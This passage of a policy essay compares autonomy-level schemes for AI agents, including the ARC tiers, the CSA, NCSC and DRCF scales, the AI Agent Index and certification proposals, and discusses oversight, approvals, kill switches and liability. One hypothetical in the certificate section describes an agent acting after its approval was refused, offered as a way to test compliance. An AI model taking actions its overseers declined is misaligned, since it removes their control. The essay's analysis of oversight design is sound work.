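The autonomy level has almost as little effect, and a reviewer who skipped it would nearly always reach the same tier. Levels L3 and L4 can raise an agent to the medium tier in borderline cases, but the written rules leave no obvious borderline cases. L5 forces the high tier, but an agent that runs without real-time oversight already scores 3 on autonomy, which is one of the twelve dimensions.

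Of the 531,441 possible sets of scores, one falls in the low tier, 4,095 in medium and the remaining 527,345 in high. Real agents won't be spread evenly among these sets, but the high tier will still be crowded. An agent that manages a company's money would be there because it can execute transactions, which scores 3. An agent that sorts one person's mailbox would also be there if it remembered that person's filing habits from month to month, because long-term memory scores 3 too.

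A company with few agents may be happy to be this cautious. In a company with hundreds, reviewers can't decide where to focus by looking at a tier that holds most of them. They can still use the twelve scores to decide, provided they look at them. The additional checklist of risk factors, such as whether an agent handles personal data or payments, also helps because it affects which controls the framework recommends, though it can't change the tier.

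### Whether reviewers would agree

All of these schemes assume that two competent people would rate the same system the same way. No one seems to have published a measurement of this for any of the agent frameworks. Zheng and colleagues make consistency between reviewers one of their design principles, but leave the study of how ratings vary to future work. Liu and Liu write that their examples don't establish reliability, and that independent evaluators must still test agreement.

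Experience with other ratings is a reason to worry about whether assessors would agree. New York's restaurant inspectors disagreed enough to make simple letter grades unreliable, and people in the car industry disagree about what J3016's levels cover. SAE publishes separate guidance, J2980, on choosing the ISO 26262 letters, which suggests that trained engineers don't always choose the same letter without help.

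Counting only full agreement can make profiles look worse than levels. Suppose two reviewers agree on any one rating 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent. They would agree on a single level 80% of the time but on all four grades of a profile only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). They would still agree on an average of 3.2 of the four grades, and they could see exactly where they differed. If the law's trigger used only two of the axes, disagreements about the other two would have no legal effect.

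The rule for combining the ratings can magnify small errors. Suppose an agent deserves no score above 2 on any of ARC's twelve dimensions, but a reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each. If a single 3 puts an agent in the high tier, this one has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of landing there by mistake. Requiring two 3s would cut that to about 12%, but it would also keep an agent with one real, serious problem out of the high tier.

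A proper study would have to account for agreement by chance. If two reviewers each assigned 80% of agents to L3 and 20% to L4 at random, they would still agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring only agreement beyond chance. If reviewers with the same 80/20 split agreed on 80% of agents, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most agents in a real company may well cluster at one or two levels, so a high raw agreement rate would prove little.

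### Who bears the cost

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the UN's global text but gave NHTSA a long list of objections to how it might work in the United States. It said carmakers would have to rearrange existing safety work to fit a new structure, and that extensive paperwork could slow updates. It also said testing might never end, because nobody had defined how many "reasonably foreseeable" situations a safety case must cover. The trade body doubted that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the text calls for, and asked who would be liable if an independent reviewer approved a system that later proved unsafe.

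The trade body's members would pay for much of this, so it has reason to stress the burden. Its worry about regulators' capacity is still hard to dismiss, because an authority that can't follow a safety case may approve whatever looks thorough. But the trade body asks for objective, measurable performance requirements rather than a level, and those would mean more measurement.

Detailed assessment also costs small manufacturers more per car. If a safety case costs £5 million, a company that sells 500,000 cars pays £10 per car, and one that sells 500 pays £10,000. According to the working papers on GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have suggested reducing this burden by letting a supplier get approval for an automated driving system as a separate unit, so that authorities wouldn't have to repeat the whole assessment for every vehicle that uses it. They also recognise that a supplier might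 withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility might become unclear.

If a regulator asks only for a level, without the detail behind it, the company saves a few days of paperwork, but other people suffer the harm from anything the level missed. Companies are well placed to complain about the paperwork, while the people who will be harmed usually can't object because they don't yet know who they are.

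Regulators can use a quick rating to decide which agents get a full review. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and rating one agent on one axis takes two hours. Rating all of them on four axes takes 8,000 hours. Rating all of them on one axis, and only the 200 highest on the other three, takes 3,200 hours. This is worthwhile only if the first axis picks out the 200 agents that most need a full review. Autonomy would be a poor choice, because an agent that works side by side with a payroll clerk is only L2 but could still do a lot of damage. Rating reversibility instead would take the same time and would probably flag that agent.

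A number can serve as an index to a fuller record, but it works best when reviewers derive it from that record. They derive both the ISO 26262 letter and the ARC tier this way, whatever the faults of ARC's formula, and both describe how much care a system needs. An autonomy level describes something narrower, and it can stay the same when an agent's tools and authority change. If someone gives the mailbox agent a company credit card and tells it to ask before large purchases, it is still L4. ARC requires reviewers to reassess an agent whenever its tools change, and here its authority score would rise. An official who kept only the level on file would have no reason to reassess the agent.

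## Whether the argument from cars carries over to AI agents

The driving levels are the main precedent for rating an AI agent's autonomy with one number, and Reavis (2026) openly relies on them in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, argues that J3016 gave regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers a vocabulary that companies deploying agents still lack. "Agent" can mean a chatbot that suggests replies or a program that changes live systems without asking anyone. A company that can't say which it has will struggle to choose controls for it or describe it to an insurer. Reavis therefore sketches six levels for agents, numbered 0 to 5 like SAE's, and asks readers whether the idea is worth developing.

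Reavis overstates how well the levels have worked for cars, since surveys show that many drivers misread them. But this doesn't defeat the argument, because the levels have worked well for engineers and officials, and company boards and insurers are more like them than like drivers. The harder question is whether AI agents share the features that make one number work for driving.

### One task and one driver

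J3016 covers a single task, driving, which has a fixed list of parts. AI agents research markets, write software and answer customers, and these tasks have no common list of parts. Defenders of levels can reply that a scale built on the user's role doesn't need such a list, because an agent can ask for approval whether it is booking a flight or editing code.

That reply is fair, but people then learn less from the level about what they have to do. The user of a Level 3 car must be ready to take over within seconds. The user of an L4 agent has to approve things, but may have a minute or a week to do it, and may not be able to judge what they are approving.

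Driving also has only one human role to replace, while an agent at work may have one person who builds it, another who sets its permissions and a third who approves what it does. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they applied the five user-role levels in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents. On business platforms, people set up a workflow by hand, and it then runs whenever an email arrives or a record changes. The index rates HubSpot's Breeze agents L1 to L3 while someone is designing them, and L5 once they run on automatic triggers.

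By the original definition, an L5 agent plans over long periods and makes all its own decisions. A Breeze agent starts from a template that a person filled in and works mainly on a company's internal records. It gets the top level because nobody is involved while it runs, even though it may not decide much.

In driving, a single number could stand for several abilities because they mostly build on one another, but in AI agents they often don't. One agent can run unwatched without planning anything, while another can plan a whole project but ask permission for each step. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude did about 80% of the execution, which makes it hard to assign a single level.

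### Settings that users can change

Having several levels in one product isn't a problem in itself, because J3016 rates individual features. A chatbot with an ordinary mode at L1 and a research mode at L3 to L5 is like a car with both cruise control and automated valet parking.

A carmaker fixes the level of each feature and the driver only chooses which feature to switch on, but the user of an agent can often change how often it asks for approval, sometimes in the middle of a task. Osmani describes an Anthropic study in which people with about 750 sessions approved actions automatically more often than people with fewer than 50, and also interrupted the agent more often. So two people may use the same product at different levels, and one person's level may rise with experience.

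Reavis recognises the difficulty and asks whether a system should have a single level at all. An agent might normally run at Level 3 and drop to Level 1 during a security incident, so the level an inspector recorded would depend on when they checked.

### What "Level 3" means on different scales

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on AI agents on 20 August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will replace it. The interim guidance describes autonomy in words. A person is "in the loop" if they approve actions beforehand, "on the loop" if they monitor the agent and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if nobody reviews what it does (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*).

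The NCSC does use numbers for isolation, with four levels of network access described by Heaton (2026) in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. Level 1 is unrestricted, Level 2 allows only approved destinations, Level 3 allows only the service that runs the AI model, and Level 4 allows no outside access.

Britain's competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators, who work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), have another scale. The DRCF's *The future of agentic AI* notes that agents vary in autonomy. The law firm Ashurst lists the regulators' five steps as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor.

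Software engineers have their own scales. The best known, by the programmer Steve Yegge, runs from using no AI to building one's own orchestrator, a system that directs many agents. Osmani's version has six levels, numbered 0 to 5.

Lassiter and Bent reproduce a five-level hierarchy by Ritchie and colleagues that ranks agents by capability rather than autonomy.

| Scale | What increases with the level | The third level |
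|---|---|---|
| J3016, for cars | The machine's share of the driving | The car drives, and the user takes over on request |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent's independence from its user | The agent leads the work and consults the user |
| CSA draft, by Reavis | How broadly people authorise actions in advance | The agent decides for itself within set boundaries |
| Osmani | How much work a developer hands over | An agent keeps working until it meets a measurable goal |
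| DRCF | The agent's independence | An "operator" completes a bounded workflow once authorised |
| NCSC network levels | How tightly the agent is shut in | The agent can contact only its model's service |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Capability | The agent changes its approach when the first one fails |

On the NCSC's network scale, unlike the others, a higher number means more restriction. If a manager told staff to keep every agent at Level 2 or below, the instruction would limit the agents' freedom on most of these scales, but on the network scale it would forbid the two safest settings.

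The terminology is also confusing. The DRCF uses "operator" for an agent that does a fair amount alone, while the user-role scale uses it for the person in charge of an agent that does very little alone. Even the NCSC's three modes have confused people. Heaton matches them, in order, to agents that only suggest, agents whose every step a person approves, and agents that act alone. That would put step-by-step approval "on the loop", although Turner's account puts it "in the loop".

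### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose a shop's invoices show the wrong date to customers in some time zones, and a developer asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent works on a separate copy of the repository, which holds the program's files and their history. It edits three files, runs the tests, corrects its work when two tests fail, and proposes the change. The developer reads the change and merges it into the shop's program.

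On the user-role scale, this fits L4 best, because the agent needs the developer only to approve the one consequential action. But if the developer sends back comments and the agent revises its work, the developer is acting more like an L3 consultant. If the developer and the agent both edit the code, it looks like L2.

Under Reavis's draft, an agent that presents every command for approval is at Level 1, and one that carries out a plan a person has approved is at Level 2. Here the developer approved neither commands nor a plan. The agent is at Level 3 because it worked within a boundary that let it change its own copy of the program but not the live one.

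Osmani would probably call it Level 2, which covers a bounded task with a clear definition of "done" and evidence such as passing tests. If the developer had instead told the agent to keep working until the invoice page loaded in under a second, it would be Level 3.

| Scale | Likeliest rating | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L3 if the developer gives feedback, L2 if they share the editing |
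| CSA draft | Level 3 | Level 2 if the developer approves a plan first |
| Osmani | Level 2 | Level 3 if the agent works towards a measured target |
| DRCF | Operator, the third of five | Assistant, if a proposed change counts as only a suggestion |
| NCSC modes | In the loop for the merge | On the loop for the edits and tests if someone watches them, out of the loop if nobody does |
| Yegge | None | The ladder rates the developer, not the agent |

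The agent can be rated 4, 3 or 2 depending on the scale, and each rating is correct. The difference could matter to a company that adopted the sign-off rules Reavis suggests. Level 2 might require approval from a manager and the security team, Level 3 from a formal review board, and Level 4 from an executive who accepts the risk in writing. If someone copied the number from a supplier's brochure without checking which scale it came from, the same invoice fix could go to any of the three for approval.

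If the company lets a second AI agent review and merge the coding agent's changes, the coding agent stays at L4 on the user-role scale, because an approver can be a machine. The NCSC's modes handle this shift better, since by their definitions people have gone from in the loop to out of the loop.

The company could also give the coding agent permission to merge its own changes. That would probably move it from L4 to L5, even though the agent itself would be the same and only a repository setting would change. Reavis similarly argues that a policy confining an agent to test systems is worthless if the agent can technically reach the live ones. An auditor confirming an agent's level therefore has to inspect the systems around it.

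### Whether one scale will win

Driving also had rival scales before NHTSA adopted SAE's, and defenders of levels can fairly say that agents are still at that stage. These agent scales are all recent, most of them from 2026, so it is too early to expect agreement.

There is also demand for a standard scale. Firms have asked the British regulators for rules tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). If those regulators based such rules on their own five-step scale, many companies in Britain would have to learn it, much as carmakers had to learn the scale that NHTSA adopted.

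The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the driving scales all measured how much of the driving the machine does. NHTSA could therefore switch to SAE's levels by renumbering. Different agent scales rank the user's role, how broad the agent's permissions are, or the way a developer works, so renumbering can't convert one into another.

Staufer and colleagues' catalogue of agents shows how awkward it is to translate between autonomy scales. To enter the catalogue, an agent had to perform most tasks independently while relying on its principal for critical decisions, which is grade A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy axis. Staufer and colleagues equate this with L2 on the user-role scale, where user and agent plan and work together. It sounds closer to L3 or even L4, where the agent does most of the work and comes back to the user for important decisions. Kevin Feng helped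 write both the user-role scale and the catalogue, so unfamiliarity with the levels can't explain the mismatch.

The top of the scale is no easier to match. The regulators' "collaborator" and "autonomous actor" were largely theoretical when their paper came out in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. Yet Staufer and colleagues had by then placed ordinary browser agents, which click through websites on a user's behalf, in the top two of their five levels. By July, Osmani was describing manager agents that start when a new task arrives, hand it to other agents and check the results. These agents fit the description of what the regulators had called theoretical fairly well. A scale meant to last as long as J3016's has to remain usable through changes that fast.

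People in a single trade might still agree on a scale fairly soon. Programmers, for example, already share tools and a clear final step, the merge, so they could settle on a few levels that they all understand. A single scale for programmers, nurses and banks would be much harder to agree on, and each group would probably need notes explaining what the levels meant in its own work.

### How the AI Agent Index assigned its levels

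The AI Agent Index is the largest published attempt to rate real products on one autonomy scale. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were general-purpose, publicly available and either popular or made by an important company. They filled in 45 fields for each product, including its autonomy level. The ratings describe the products as of 31 December 2025.

The raters used documents, websites, demonstrations and papers, and opened accounts where they could, but they did not test how the agents behaved. If a product was configurable, the raters assessed the most capable version that was easy to set up. A customer who leaves every approval switched on may therefore have a less autonomous agent than the one rated.

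| Type of agent | Number | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | Mostly L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Business workflow agents, during design | 13 | L1 to L2 |
| The same agents, once deployed | | Often L3 to L5 |

The levels are useful here because they show at a glance that browser agents tend to give users fewer chances to step in than chat applications do, and that a business agent can be far more independent in use than it seemed to its builder.

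Individual ratings are less informative because most products cover a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent is rated L2 to L4, which rules out only two of the five levels. Breeze covers every level except L4 if design and deployment both count.

It is also hard to know how consistent the ratings are. At least one other member of the team reviewed every entry, and they resolved 37 discrepancies in 1,350 fields, or about 3%. But those fields include facts such as release dates. Only 30 were autonomy ratings, so the discrepancies could have affected all of them or none. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

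The user-role levels were also meant to help designers decide which controls to build, but rating an existing product doesn't guarantee that it has them. An L5 agent should have an emergency off switch, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents, including Breeze, which they rate L5 when deployed. Breeze may well have an undocumented switch. But a buyer who relied on the level would assume it had one, and would have to read the separate field on stopping to know to ask.

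### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose using levels to issue autonomy certificates, a more demanding use than cataloguing agents. A government agency, nonprofit or company would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would supply a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes.

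The best argument for these certificates is that they help developers combine several agents in one system. If every agent is L1, they all wait for instructions, and if every agent is L5, they may hardly communicate, and people will find the system hard to steer or audit. A developer choosing agents from different companies therefore needs to know how much each one will stop and ask. A single number suits this purpose well because that is the property the level measures.

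Testing an agent's level is harder. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks with more help from a user each round. In the first round the user does nothing, and an agent that passes enough tasks is rated L5. If it fails, the user approves or rejects its actions, as at L4, then offers advice, as at L3, and so on until the agent passes enough tasks.

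The level depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks alone, 72% with approvals and 85% with advice. The agent is L3 with a pass mark of 80%, L4 with 70% and L5 with 60%. A better AI model inside the same product could also raise the level, although Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from capability.

The test also measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to guarantee how much help the agent will wait for. An unreliable agent that never asks anyone anything would do badly alone and might be rated L2. Its owner could still leave it running unsupervised, which is when an unreliable agent does the most damage. A certifier could check the guarantee more directly by refusing to approve an action and seeing whether the agent takes it anyway.

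Even a correct level may be a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a person to click "approve" first. The two are at different levels, but their risks are similar if the person always clicks. Feng and colleagues use this example to criticise safety policies based only on whether an agent can finish a task alone. The example is an equally strong objection to a rule that treats L5 agents strictly and L4 agents lightly.

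### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Soder and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the law classify agents by autonomy to help settle liability. The idea resembles Britain's treatment of self-driving cars.

A simple rule for agents might make users liable for harm up to L4, because they approve the important actions, and developers liable at L5. But many users can turn approvals off, so a company worried about its coding agent could escape liability by supervising it less. To prevent this, the law would have to base liability on the setting that the developer designed or an authority approved, as the British driving law does, regardless of what the user chose.

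There may also be more than two parties who could be at fault. Staufer and colleagues point out that a deployed business agent is the joint product of a platform and the business that configures it, and that neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed. A third company often supplies the AI model. If an agent on such a platform emails private records to the wrong customers, its autonomy level doesn't show whose mistake it was.

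British regulators start from a different principle. In the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority explains that using AI doesn't change a business's legal obligations, and that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do. On that principle, a shop that gives its agent more freedom is just as responsible for the results.

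DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the four regulators' joint statement of 30 October 2026, also works from existing law, setting out how it applies to personal AI agents. The regulators followed it in November with a letter to ministers which, according to DRCF (2026), sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

If a business is responsible at every autonomy level, the level doesn't determine who pays. It could still help determine what precautions the business should have taken, which may be closer to what firms mean when they ask for rules tied to levels. For example, a court might reasonably expect a business to constantly monitor an agent that pays suppliers unaided, but expect much less monitoring of one that only drafts the payments.

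The difference from driving is justified. The person in a self-driving car has been told they may stop watching the road, while a business that uses an AI agent chose to use it, decided how closely to supervise it, and can stop using it.

An employee who has to approve 200 of an agent's actions a day is much more like the person in the car. They will miss things, and a bright line could protect them from blame for an arrangement their employer designed. But the line would have to depend on how many approvals they face and how long they have for each, and none of the levels includes either.

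### One person with many agents

That employee's problem grows when several agents need approval at once. Osmani argues that this kind of work doesn't fit on a single ladder, because most debates about autonomy confuse agency with orchestration. Agency is how far one agent may go by itself, and orchestration is how many agents run at once and who coordinates them. Osmani thinks Yegge's ladder was a reasonable measure in early 2026, when most developers still worked with one agent at a time, but has since become too simple.

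Osmani nonetheless offers a single ladder of six levels. Up to Level 3, each step mostly gives one agent more freedom. At Level 4 several agents run in parallel, and at Level 5 a manager agent coordinates them. Like SAE's levels, the ladder merges two axes into one.

The combined ladder can give a developer a higher level even when each of their agents has less freedom. For example, a developer who leaves a single agent running all night to make a website faster is at Level 3, while one who runs twelve agents on twelve small bug fixes and reads every change is at Level 4.

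Rating each agent separately doesn't solve this either. Suppose each of the twelve agents proposes five changes a day, and it takes ten minutes to review a change properly. Reviewing one agent's changes would take the developer 50 minutes a day, but reviewing all twelve agents' changes would take ten hours. The developer will skim most of the changes or stop reading them. Each agent would still be rated L4 with a human approver, just as it would be if it were the developer's only agent.

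Osmani advises setting the level by how well people can check and undo the work, not by the name of the task. An agent can safely have more freedom when rewriting part of a payment system with thorough tests and a quick way to restore the old version than when updating documentation whose accuracy nobody can easily check, even though the payment work may sound more dangerous. Osmani also warns against treating a high level as a status symbol, because this leads teams to give agents more freedom than their checks can support.
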